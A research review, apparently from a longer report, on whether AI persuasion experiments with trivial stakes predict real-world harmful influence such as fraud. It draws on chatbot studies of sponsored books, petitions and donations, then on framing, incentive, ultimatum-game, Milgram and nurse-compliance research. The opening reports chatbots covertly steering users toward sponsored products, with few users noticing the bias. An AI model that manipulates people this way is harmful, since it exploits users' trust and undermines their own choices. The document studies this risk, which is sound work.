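Since a fifth of the books were sponsored, about 20% of people would have chosen one by chance. Listing the sponsored books first barely changed how many people chose one. Persuasion by the chatbots greatly increased the number, partly because they added caveats to the other books or described them so flatly that people had little reason to want one. Only 22% of people who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, as did 15% of those who used the one that hid its intent.

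It is harder to say what anyone lost. The software picked the sponsored books at random, so they were no worse on average than the rest. Participants paid nothing for their books, and the researchers asked them not to look up the books elsewhere. At the end, about two-thirds of participants swapped their book for $1, so for most of them the decision that the chatbot had influenced was worth less than a dollar, even though the books cost $7.40 on average. In a pilot that offered $2, almost everyone took the money.

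The swap also shows how much the measured effect of persuasion depends on the choice of outcome. Persuasion had a large effect on which book people picked, but no detectable effect on whether they would give up $1 to keep it. The researchers had predicted that people who shopped with a chatbot would keep their books more often. They take the result as a sign of real conviction, since people the chatbot had steered kept their books about as often as everyone else. That reading is reasonable, but the result also gives no evidence that the chatbot could get people to spend more.

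After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, participants could decide again. In the three persuasion groups, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points.

### Real signatures and donations

The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues used real petitions. To sign one, a participant had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and accept updates from the campaign. The researchers counted only people who completed these steps. The details went to the campaign and the researchers kept no copy, so debriefing did not undo the signature. A signature was therefore a more lasting commitment than a donation to DeepMind's invented non-profit, although the likely harm was some unwanted email.

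The first of the two experiments also varied the money at stake, which hardly any AI study has done. Participants received a bonus of £0.50, £1, £2 or £4 and could donate any part of it to the organisation behind the petition. The chatbot increased donations by 8p on average, or 4.9% of the bonus. Among people who received £2 or £4, the increase was 12p, which is about 4% if equal numbers received each sum. The effect as a share of the bonus therefore hardly shrank when people had more to give. But the largest bonus was £4, which is too little to justify extending the pattern to much larger sums, such as a pension.

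The participants could also raise money by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, at 3p a click. The chatbot added only 2.3 clicks on average, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty. Tedious work may be a better test of commitment than a signature, and the chatbot was less successful at getting people to do it. At the end, participants could send the money they had raised to another charity. Those who had talked with the persuasive chatbot were 11.3 percentage points more likely to keep it with the original charity.

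*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compares Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour. Participants chatted by text with a canvasser or Claude, without knowing whether their partner was human. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

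The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, and the AI raised it by 21.3p. Much of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts. The share of participants who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. The difference in that share is more relevant to the risk of an all-or-nothing act, such as handing over a password.

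The canvassers also worked under unusual conditions, since they had to type every message without pasting in prepared text and could not start a reply while waiting for their partner's next message. In any case, the result concerns a gift of no more than £1 to a well-known charity, which most people would consider a good thing to do.

### Why changed opinions are a poor guide to changed behaviour

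Nearly all the larger effects so far were on opinions or choices that put nothing at stake for participants. Across the 15 chatbot versions in their first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found a near-zero correlation (0.05) between effects on opinions and effects on signing. Their second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies, including emotional appeals, concrete plans for acting and a series of growing commitments. Across those strategies, the correlation was 0.18.

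With only eight data points, the usual calculation puts the true correlation anywhere between about −0.6 and +0.8. Chance variation would also hide a real link. Each version in the first experiment had only about 430 participants, so sampling error alone would move its effect on signing by roughly two percentage points either way. The second experiment had larger groups, but its strategies had similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 points above the control group. With so little variation to explain, even a good predictor may show little correlation.

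Comparing types of argument gives better evidence, because each group is much larger. In the first experiment, chatbots that supplied facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for chatbots with randomly chosen instructions. The effects on signing were almost the same, at about 12 and 13 percentage points. In both experiments, versions that left people feeling they had learned more had larger effects on opinions, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85. The correlations with effects on signing were slightly negative.

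Part of the explanation may be that the chatbots changed some people's opinions and other people's behavior. Opinions moved mostly among participants who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who did. Someone who has long wanted to protect trees may need only a prompt and a link to sign. A survey would record hardly any change in her opinion, even though the chatbot got her to sign. The same could be true of fraud. A saver who already wants a better return does not need to be persuaded to want one, so a study of opinions might miss the people most at risk.

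This is a serious problem for anyone who extrapolates from attitude studies. A developer might test two versions of a chatbot and release the one that shifts opinions less as the safer choice. On this evidence, that version might produce just as many signatures, or more. The size of the effect on attitudes doesn't predict the size of the effect on behavior either. In the second experiment, support for the petitions moved by only 0.15 standard deviations on average, while signing rose by nearly 20 percentage points.

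Attitude studies can still be informative. The canvassers also lost to the AI in an opinion experiment on British policy questions. They shifted opinions by 6.9 percentage points on average, and the AI models shifted them by 5.9 points more. That gave the AI a little under twice the canvassers' effect on opinions, compared with about three times their effect on donations. The causes being argued for and the AI's instructions differed between the two experiments, so the ratios are not strictly comparable, but the AI did better in both. A big difference between two persuaders may show up in both opinions and behaviour, even if small differences between sets of instructions do not.

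### Scoring the stakes

The table scores the main experiments on each component of stakes. A dash means the experiment put nothing of that kind at risk.

The column for moral wrong is empty because no participant had to decide whether to cheat, steal or hurt anyone. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, chatbots argued for false claims, but the outcome measured was belief. The column for losses to other people has one entry, a few pounds that might have gone to a different charity. The remaining columns have more entries, but no participant faced a personal loss that was both large and lasting. The experiment with some of the largest odds ratios has only the entry "imagined".

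Google DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to test what King calls "even higher-stakes situations". Her example is conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, in which people might be easier to influence. Even if they are, such a test would not by itself fill either of the two emptiest columns.

| Experiment | Most the participant could lose | What remained after debriefing | Loss to others | Moral wrong | Real or imagined |
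|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues, policy | A $3 bonus | No donation took place | — | — | Participants believed it was real |
| Akbulut and colleagues, finance | 50 cents | No investment took place | — | — | $1,000 imagined; participants believed the $1 was real |
| Akbulut and colleagues, health | Their bonus | No supplement existed | — | — | Participants believed it was real |
| Hidden incentives, 233 people | — | — | — | — | Imagined |
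| *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* | A book they might have liked better, or $1 | Participants could choose again between book and cash | — | — | Participants believed they would get the book; they received its price |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Up to £4, and the privacy of a name and email address | The signature and any donation | A few pounds that another charity might have received | — | Real |
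| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, donations | £1 | The donation | — | — | Real |

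## Check whether larger stakes weaken framing and other biases

None of the AI experiments compared a trivial loss with a serious one, but economists and psychologists have studied the effect of raising the stakes in simpler tasks for decades. Very large stakes make people take longer to decide. Whether they also make people harder to mislead depends on why the influence worked.

### Framing with imagined and real outcomes

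The standard example of framing, in which wording alone changes people's choices, is the disease problem from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Participants imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying under the first, and a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would under the second.

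| Wording | Chose the certain outcome | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 22% | 78% |

The wording changed the share choosing the certain outcome by 50 percentage points, an odds ratio of about 9. The result is also reliable. FORRT's *Framing Effect* describes a replication in which choices reversed in 31 of 36 laboratories (86%), and none of the other five found an opposite effect.

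Most framing effects are much smaller than the one in the disease problem. Anton Kühberger pooled 136 papers in a 1998 meta-analysis and put the average effect at about 0.3 standard deviations. That corresponds to an odds ratio of roughly 1.7, enough to raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% to about 63%. Anyone who uses the disease problem to estimate the effect of wording will therefore overestimate it, whatever the stakes.

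Nobody's life depended on the answers, but Tversky and Kahneman found reversals with both real and imagined money. In 2002, Kühberger, Michael Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Josef Perner compared real and hypothetical choices directly and found that the two largely matched for both small and large payoffs.

In *Why use real and hypothetical payoffs?*, Kühberger (2001) argued that imagined payoffs are good enough for studying decisions because decision making is "hypothetical to its very core". Someone choosing between two real gambles still has to imagine how each might turn out. He accepted that features of the context can alter the decision process, but thought it a waste of money to run every experiment with both real and imagined payoffs without a theory of which features matter. That policy is reasonable for a laboratory studying gambles, but less helpful for someone worried about fraud, where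 the context differs from the laboratory in almost every respect.

### Doctors, patients and lung cancer

People might take more care over a serious subject, or one they know well. McNeil and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors to imagine having lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery gave better odds of living for years, but about one patient in ten died during the operation or soon after. Some participants were shown the results as chances of living and others as chances of dying.

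Among people choosing between surgery and radiation, those who read about deaths found radiation more attractive because it carried no immediate risk. Tversky and Kahneman report in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* that 18% of participants chose radiation when they read survival figures and 44% when they read mortality figures. The effect was no smaller for experienced doctors than for patients. According to *Puzzle*, a teaching example from Statistics.com, 84% of doctors chose surgery when they read that 90% of patients survived the first month, and 50% when they read that 10% died.

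So neither a serious subject nor medical training protects people from framing. But none of the participants was actually choosing a treatment for lung cancer. Both treatments were also defensible, so the wording only had to move people from one reasonable option to another. Persuading a doctor to choose a plainly worse treatment would presumably take more than a change of wording.

### A month's income for a right answer

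The best evidence on very large incentives comes from Kenya, where researchers could afford to offer sums that mattered. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, recruited 1,236 students in Nairobi and tested four well-known errors:

- **Base-rate neglect** is ignoring how rare something is. In one problem, 1% of women have breast cancer, a test detects 80% of cases and it wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has about an 8% chance of having cancer, but most people give a much higher figure.
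- **Anchoring** is letting an irrelevant number affect an estimate. The students generated a number from their phone number and year of birth, then estimated things such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter.
- **Failure of contingent thinking** showed up in a card puzzle, in which students had to work out which cards could prove a rule false.
- **Intuitive reasoning** is giving the answer that comes to mind first. If a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, many people say that the ball costs 10. It costs 5.

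All the students first answered questions about one error without a bonus, then questions about another with a bonus of either $1.30 or $130 for a correct answer. The larger bonus was slightly more than the median student's monthly income and equivalent to about $2,350 in the United States. The students had good reason to believe the offer because the laboratory strictly forbids deceiving participants.

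The students with the larger bonus took 39% longer on average. The table shows what they gained from the extra time. The last column gives the largest improvement consistent with the data, taken from the top of the 95% confidence interval.

| Task | Correct with $1.30 bonus | Change with $130 bonus | Largest plausible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive reasoning | 38% | +10 points | 18 points |
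| Base rates, stated as probabilities | 11% | −3 points | 4 points |
| Base rates, stated as frequencies with a diagram | 25% | +8 points | 18 points |
| Card puzzle, abstract | 19% | −5 points | 3 points |
| Card puzzle, about under-age drinking | 59% | +3 points | 14 points |

Only the improvement in intuitive reasoning was statistically significant. Anchoring did not decline. Students' estimates rose by 0.49 for every extra point in the irrelevant number when the bonus was small, and by 0.51 when it was large.

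The researchers asked 68 people, mostly experimental economists, to forecast the results, and they overestimated the effect of the bonuses. On average, they predicted that performance would improve by about 25% when the small bonus replaced no bonus, and by another 25% when the large one replaced the small one. Since experts made this mistake, feeling sure that people reason better when serious money is involved is weak evidence that they do.

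Enke and colleagues think the students lacked the right way of looking at the problems, which extra effort does not easily supply. Within each group, spending an additional minute on a question was associated with only about one percentage point more accuracy. The exception fits this explanation, because a student who stops to check the intuitive answer to the bat-and-ball problem can see that it is wrong. Tversky and Kahneman made much the same argument in the 1980s. They said that incentives focus attention and prolong deliberation, so they prevent careless errors better than they correct a faulty intuition.

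This experiment is the best study of very large stakes, but it has two limitations. The students worked alone under something like exam conditions, without the time or advice that a saver might have. The researchers also left out framing on purpose, because they wanted tasks with an objectively correct answer, and there is no correct answer to whether one should gamble with 600 lives. The studies that do test framing didn't use very large stakes, so they don't show whether such stakes weaken it.

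### Where money does change behaviour

An older review, Camerer and Hogarth's *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (1999), covers a much wider range of tasks, though with smaller sums. It compared 74 studies in which researchers varied what participants could earn. The most common result was no difference in average performance. Incentives helped mainly where more attention or persistence was enough to improve results, as in memory tests and clerical work. In one study, participants tried to remember 28 procedures that an auditor might look for. Those who earned ten cents an item, with a bonus for the best, recalled 12.0 on average, while those on a flat fee recalled 9.8. When participants only had to recognise the procedures on a list, the incentives hardly helped.

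In a few tasks, incentives made people do worse. Participants in one study used students' grades to predict which students had won honours, and received a simple formula that was right 70% of the time. Unpaid participants mostly followed the formula and got 66% right. Those paid ten cents per correct prediction tended to trust their own judgement instead, and got 63% right. The difference is small, but something similar may happen with fraud. "Never send money to someone you have not met" is also a simple rule, and a person who thinks hard about a large investment may find reasons why it doesn't apply this time, especially if a fraudster suggests some.

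Camerer and Hogarth also noticed that introducing a small incentive changed behaviour more often than increasing a small incentive did. When choices are imaginary, people say they would be more generous and take more risks than they actually do for money. For AI studies, this suggests that the gap between an imaginary investment and a real $1 investment may matter more than the gap between $1 and $20. However, Camerer and Hogarth mostly gathered studies they happened to know of rather than searching systematically, and they told readers they could regard the paper as an informed essay.

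The evidence on anchoring conflicts. Camerer and Hogarth list it among the errors that incentives can reduce, but the students in Nairobi showed no improvement when offered a hundred times as much money.

### When resisting becomes expensive

The clearest case of behaviour changing at high stakes comes from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money with another, the responder. If the responder accepts, they split it that way, and if not, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but at ordinary stakes people often refuse offers below 20–30% of the sum because they find them unfair.

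Steffen Andersen, Seda Ertaç and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in Indian villages in an experiment published in 2011. The sums ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees ($0.41 to $410 at the time). The largest was about a year's income, according to *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a summary of the experiment. The researchers set the game up to encourage unfair offers, because they would otherwise have seen too few refusals. Responders still refused more than a quarter of the offers when about a month's income was at stake, but one in 24 when a year's income was at stake.

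The sample of 24, with one refusal, is small, and the true refusal rate could be as high as about 20%. The fall in refusals is still striking, and it occurred at higher stakes than those in the Nairobi experiment, where the largest bonus was also about a month's income. So the Nairobi experiment cannot rule out that people behave differently when they could lose all their savings.

However, refusing a tenth of 20 rupees costs 2 rupees, while refusing a tenth of 20,000 costs 2,000. The responders were reacting to this higher cost rather than correcting a mistake, and they may have resented low offers as much as ever.

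Other research on these games has found smaller effects. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) pooled 31 studies with 3,233 participants and analysed offers but not refusals. Larger stakes had almost no effect on offers in the ultimatum game (0.02 standard deviations). In the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse, people gave a slightly smaller share when the stakes were larger (0.14 standard deviations). This reduction was greater in studies with a bigger gap between the low and high stakes.

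It is less clear how larger stakes affect refusals in the ultimatum game. In the working paper *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, Cameron (1995) raised the stakes for participants in Indonesia to three times their monthly spending and found responders just as willing to refuse a given percentage. Yet Enke and colleagues count the published version, from 1999, among the studies in which high stakes brought behaviour closer to self-interest.

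If price explains the change in India, it should also affect some kinds of persuasion. A participant may give a charity 50p because a chatbot was pleasant or made her feel guilty. She is less likely to give £5,000 for either reason, so effects that depend on pleasantness or guilt should shrink as the cost of complying rises.

But a fraudster can offer the large sum as a reward for agreeing. The Indian responders accepted treatment that they would have rejected for less money, because saying no meant giving up a fortune. Someone who believes that an investment will double her savings also expects to lose a large sum by backing out, so she may put up with secrecy, rudeness or odd demands that would have ended a conversation about £10. Larger stakes give people more reason to make whichever choice they believe will leave them better off, and much of a fraudster's work is changing that belief.

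### When the outcome matters personally

Psychologists have studied persuasion more directly, by changing how much a message matters to the listener. In the experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, 145 students at the University of Missouri heard a recording in favour of making final-year students pass a comprehensive exam before they could graduate. The researchers randomly varied three things:

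- when the change would take effect, which was either the next year, when it would affect the students, or in ten years, when it would not;
- who had supposedly written the report behind the recording, which was either a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor or a class at a local high school;
- whether the eight arguments were strong or weak.

Students who would not have to take the exam agreed with the commission significantly more than with the high-school class. For students who might have to take it, the source made no significant difference, but the quality of the arguments mattered more.

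Other studies found a similar pattern with different cues. Chaiken (1980) found that involved participants changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and whether they liked the speaker had no effect. Uninvolved participants were swayed by whether they liked the speaker but not by the number of arguments. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found that sports celebrities in an advert had more influence on people who cared little about the product, while strong arguments had more influence on those who cared a lot.

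These results may not mean that people are safer when more is at stake. The researchers in the Missouri experiment called arguments "strong" if they had mostly produced favourable thoughts in an earlier test, so a strong argument was one that listeners found convincing, whether or not it was true. One argument was that exams had reversed a fall in test scores at other universities. A student listening through headphones could think carefully about that claim but couldn't check it.

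Greater stakes may therefore weaken the effect of crude cues, such as an impressive title or a likeable manner, while leaving a well-argued falsehood as persuasive as before. The falsehood could even become more persuasive, because people pay closer attention to the argument. Chatbots are well suited to exploit this because they can supply facts and figures, real or invented, on almost any subject. The chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues told to argue from facts had the largest effects on opinion. Appeals to fear or guilt may be less useful to chatbots even when little is at stake, since participants in the Google DeepMind study were less likely to be persuaded when the chatbot used them.

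Careful thought protects people from a false claim only if they know enough to doubt it or can look it up. Researchers could test how much checking matters by letting half the participants search the web before deciding and varying the stakes in both groups.

The Missouri result needs some caution because each combination of conditions had only about 18 students, and the difference in how much the source mattered barely reached statistical significance. The study measured opinion, and even students who heard that the exam would start next year rated its likelihood at only 5.5 out of 11. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a dissertation, reports that later experiments on this kind of involvement gave "somewhat unstable results" and attributes this partly to how much people already know about the topic. Crude cues can also still work when real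 money is involved, as researchers found with loan advertising in South Africa.

### The missing adversary and the missing loss

In most of these tasks, nobody is trying to mislead the participant. A framing problem is a short, fixed text, while a fraudster reads the target's reply and tries a different approach. Raising the stakes in a laboratory changes only the participant's incentives, but outside the laboratory a larger sum also gives the fraudster a reason to work harder.

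Participants also could win money but could not lose their own. The students in Nairobi kept a fee of 450 shillings however badly they answered, and the villagers in India risked nothing they had owned before the experiment. People might be more careful when they could lose their savings than when they could miss a bonus. But they might also take more risks, since people in the disease problem were far more willing to gamble when the outcomes were described as losses. A victim who has already sent $50,000 may see one more payment as her only chance of getting it back.

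These studies involved almost no harm to other people. The deaths in the disease problem were imaginary, and the only real harm to another person was the money a proposer lost when a responder refused the offer. The studies therefore don't show whether people would resist a chatbot more strongly if it tried to persuade them to hurt a stranger.

### Which effects to expect to shrink

We can judge whether an influence effect will shrink as stakes rise by considering what the person would have to do to resist it. If they would only need to slow down, ignore a superficial cue or weigh what they could lose, the effect will probably shrink somewhat. If they would need knowledge that they lack and cannot easily get, it is reasonable to assume no reduction until someone has tested it. Many AI studies report only a total effect, which may combine several kinds of influence, so high stakes alone don't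 justify lowering those estimates.

| Why the influence works | What to expect as stakes rise | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The person answers too quickly | Some reduction | A 10-point gain in accuracy in the intuitive reasoning task of Enke and colleagues, for a month's income |
| The source seems expert or likeable | A reduction, if the person can follow the arguments | Petty and colleagues and Chaiken; opinions only |
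| Complying is a cheap way to be kind or polite | A reduction once complying becomes expensive | Slightly smaller gifts in the studies pooled by Larney and colleagues; otherwise an inference from refusals in India |
| Wording tips a choice between reasonable options | Little change at modest stakes; unknown at large ones | Tversky and Kahneman, with real money; McNeil and colleagues, with an imagined illness |
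| The person misunderstands a hard problem | Little or no change up to a month's income | The base-rate and abstract card tasks of Enke and colleagues |
| A false argument is convincing and hard to check | No reduction, and possibly an increase | An inference from Petty and colleagues, who did not compare true arguments with false ones |

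## Check whether people comply with harmful requests

The studies of incentives rarely asked participants to hurt anybody. Psychologists have run experiments that do since the early 1960s, usually faking the harm, and compliance has ranged from one person in 40 to nearly everyone. Details of the setting, such as whether people can ask a colleague, explain much more of this variation than the seriousness of the harm, which explains little.

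### Small requests that lead to large ones

Scams often begin with a request that is easy to grant, like Kyle Holder's small first transfer. This technique is known as the foot in the door, and Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the classic experiments on it in 1966. They telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked a few questions about the soap they used at home. Three days later they asked the women to let five or six men into the house for two hours to go through the cupboards and list the products. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who had received no earlier call.

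In their second experiment, the big request was to put up a large, badly lettered "Drive Carefully" sign in the front garden. Only 17% agreed when this was the first request they heard. Among people who had accepted a tiny sign about safe driving two weeks earlier, 76% agreed, although a different person made the second request. Even signing a petition on another subject raised agreement from 17% to about 47%. The researchers recorded only whether people agreed, and never sent the men or put up the signs.

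Most later results were much weaker. Arthur Beaman and colleagues pooled the research in 1983 and found a real but weak effect. Nearly half of the studies showed no effect or an effect in the opposite direction. Meta-analyses from the 1980s put the average correlation between the small request and later compliance at roughly 0.1 to 0.2. A correlation of 0.15 is equivalent to compliance rising from about 43% to 58%, an odds ratio of about 1.8, compared with about 16 for the rise from 17% to 76%.

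Simply Psychology's *Compliance Techniques in Psychology* lists two situations in which the foot-in-the-door technique fails: when the same person makes both requests, and when people get something for complying. Both are normal in an investment scam, where one friendly stranger makes every request and the victim sees early profits. Escalation in a scam therefore probably works differently from the process Freedman and Fraser proposed, in which people who do a small favour come to see themselves as helpful. Experiments on favours don't measure how much more a victim would invest after seeing false profits.

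### Milgram's shock experiments

Stanley Milgram's procedure also moved in small steps, but towards injuring someone. For the first published version, *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963), he recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 for what he told them was a study of memory. He paid them $4.50, which they could keep whatever happened.

1. Each man met a mild-mannered accountant who seemed to be another volunteer, and they drew slips of paper for the roles of teacher and learner. Both slips said "Teacher". The accountant worked for Milgram and always became the learner.
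2. The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode. He said that the shocks could be extremely painful but would cause no permanent tissue damage.
3. The teacher received a real shock of 45 volts as a sample.
4. He then sat at a machine with 30 switches, running from 15 to 450 volts, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock". He tested the learner on pairs of words and gave a shock for each mistake, moving up one switch every time.
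5. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and then fell silent. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer.
6. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter had four set replies, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the teacher still refused, the session ended.

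The learner received no shocks. Twenty-six of the 40 men (65%) went on to 450 volts, and nobody stopped before 300. Many sweated, trembled or stuttered. With only 40 participants, the true share could be anywhere from about 50% to 78%.

That 65% comes from one of 23 versions. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined data from the 21 versions in which going to 450 volts meant obeying the experimenter. Of the 740 participants, 43.6% went to 450 volts, but the share varied widely between versions.

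| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else pressed the switches while the participant read the questions | 37 of 40 |
| Learner pounded on the wall but did not cry out | 26 of 40 |
| Learner mentioned heart trouble at the start | 26 of 40 |
| Learner cried out from the next room (the standard version) | 25 of 40 |
| Learner sat in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Participant held the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
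| Experimenter left and gave a phone number | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters disagreed about continuing | 4 of 20 |
| Learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two other teachers refused to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Participant chose the voltage | 1 of 40 |

Textbooks leave much of this out. Nine of the versions appeared in none of the ten that Haslam and colleagues checked. *Manufacturing Pessimism* argues that selective reporting helped lead people to treat the experiments as conclusive about human nature.

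Milgram came closest to raising the stakes in the version where the learner had heart trouble. The learner was in more danger, yet one more person obeyed than in the standard version. In a repeat with different actors, 20 out of 40 people obeyed. After adjusting for other differences between versions, Haslam and colleagues found no detectable effect of the learner's vulnerability. This is a weak test, because the standard script already included some complaints about his heart. Obedience fell by more than half when the learner was brought closer, from the version where he pounded on a wall to the one where the participant had to hold his hand down, although the shocks were no more dangerous.

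Explicit direction mattered even more. When participants could choose the voltage, they had the same 30 small steps but almost nobody went to the maximum, so small steps were evidently not enough without someone telling people to take the next one.

Fear of an open clash may explain much of the obedience. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) report in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* that an average of 11% of people went to the end in versions where they could stop without confronting the experimenter, compared with 55% where they could not. Their own experiment ended at 150 volts, a limit Jerry Burger introduced. In it, 36 of 40 participants gave every shock, compared with 31 of 40 among those who had first spent eight minutes teaching the learner. That difference could be due to chance, but the participants who had taught first needed more prompting.

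The experimenter could get people to comply without good arguments. In *Please continue*, Kaposi (2021) analysed tapes of 140 sessions and found that the experimenter said "Please continue" almost three times as often as the other three prods combined. The phrase nearly always worked, whereas participants tended to walk out when he argued with them. This comparison overstates the phrase's effect, because he tried it first and used the other prods only on people who were already resisting. Still, a researcher who judged his influence by how persuasive he sounded would have badly underestimated it.

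Participants also took little care over the study they were supposedly helping. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, reports Kaposi and David Sumeghy's analysis of 136 recordings. Participants who went to the end skipped or spoiled part of the memory test in 48.4% of shock sequences, often by reading the next question over the learner's screams. The rate was 30.6% among those who eventually quit. We can't tell from the tapes whether stress or indifference caused this, but people kept pressing the switches when the stated reason for doing so mostly no longer applied.

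### Whether participants believed in the shocks

Anyone who guessed that the learner was acting could go to 450 volts without believing that he was hurting anybody. If most participants guessed this, the experiments would provide little evidence about people's willingness to do harm.

Milgram sent participants a questionnaire asking whether they had believed the learner was getting painful shocks, and published the answers in his 1974 book. About 56% said they had fully believed it, and another 24% had doubts but thought it was probably true. Much of the disagreement since then is about how to count the second group. Gizmodo reports that Milgram put the share of believers at 75%, while the historian Gina Perry puts it at about half.

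Perry and three colleagues analysed 656 of the questionnaires from the archive. Perry told PsyPost that participants who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter (Dolan, 2019, *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims*). The resulting paper, *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, draws on an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, full believers gave weaker shocks on average than everyone else.

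Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris reject this reading in the Scientific American article *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*. They say that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief that the shocks were real, and ask why people would have been so distressed by shocks they knew were fake.

Milgram's published figures fit parts of both accounts. Among those who defied him, 62.5% said they had fully believed the shocks were real, compared with 48% of those who obeyed. Including those who thought the shocks were probably real raises the figures to 85% and 74%. The figures for full belief imply that about 38% of full believers obeyed to the end, compared with about 52% of everyone else. The odds of obeying were therefore about 1.8 times as high for everyone else as for full believers. That ratio is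 smaller than Perry's, which presumably comes from her team's more elaborate statistical model.

Even that gap may be overstated. Participants answered after Milgram had told them the shocks were fake, and someone who had gone to 450 volts had a strong motive to remember doubting they were real. Dolan mentions an earlier analysis of 91 interviews recorded straight after the sessions. Most obedient participants said they had carried on because the learner was not really being harmed. Some may have meant that the shocks were fake, and others that they were painful but safe, as the experimenter had promised. The second group had believed a lie about the danger, much as fraud victims do, so their obedience is still evidence about manipulation.

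Charles Sheridan and Richard King suspected that Milgram's participants had been playing along, according to Hoax Museum's *Shock the Puppy*, so in 1972 they had 26 students give real shocks to a puppy instead of fake shocks to an actor. The shocks were painful but weaker than labelled. Coggle's *Obedience to Authority with an Authentic Victim*, a brief user-made summary, reports that 54% of the men and all of the women continued to the highest shock level. Some students wept, paced or tried to coax the puppy out of the way.

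The difference between the sexes may not be real, because there were only 13 men and 13 women, and another experiment with a small dog found that women gave less shock than men. People may also do things to an animal that they would refuse to do to a person. Still, about three-quarters of the students kept hurting an animal whose pain they could see, which makes it hard to argue that people obey only when they don't believe the shocks are real.

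Perry's analysis means that a harmful-compliance experiment with a thin cover story will probably overstate how often people would comply in real situations. Researchers should measure whether participants believe the cover story, preferably before revealing the deception, and report the believers' results separately. Sheridan and King's experiment limits how far researchers should lower their estimates to account for disbelief. In Milgram's own data, counting only full believers lowers the obedience rate from 44% to 38%, a much smaller drop than moving the experimenter out of the room produced.

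Other experiments used harms that participants had less reason to doubt. In the 1980s, Dutch psychologists Wim Meeus and Quinten Raaijmakers told participants to make disparaging remarks to a job applicant during a test, and told them that he would not get the job if he failed. More than 90% made all the remarks. Obedience was far lower when participants had to accept legal liability for any damage, so a risk to themselves restrained them. Making disparaging remarks is closer than giving electric shocks to what a chatbot might ask someone to do, because it harms a person through words.

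*What we say and what we do* compared imagined harm with real harm directly. Participants could keep money or give it up to spare another person electric shocks, and they kept more of it when the shocks were real. The researchers had excluded anyone who expressed disbelief. A survey about that choice would have made people look kinder than they were, which is the opposite of the error that Perry found in Milgram's work. (Milder ways to study obedience exist, including the virtual learner in Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*.)

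### Nurses and an excessive dose

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published an experiment they had run in working hospitals. A man calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses, each alone on a ward in the evening, and asked them to give a patient 20 milligrams of Astroten, a drug made up by the researchers. The capsules held only sugar, but the label listed a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams. The nurses did not know the doctor, the drug was not on the ward's approved list, and hospital rules did not allow such orders by telephone. Twenty-one of the 22 prepared the dose and set off to give it before a researcher stopped them.

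Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson changed some of these details in an experiment published in 1977. The caller ordered about three times the usual dose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew well, and used the name of a doctor on the hospital's staff. The nurses were free to talk to colleagues. Only two of the 18 nurses prepared to give the dose as ordered.

Compliance was 95% in Hofling's experiment and 11% in Rank and Jacobson's, although both orders put a patient at risk of an overdose. Chance can't explain a gap that large, even in such small samples. The large bonus in the Nairobi experiment made far less difference. Someone who adjusted Hofling's result only for the size of the overdose would have predicted Rank and Jacobson's very badly.

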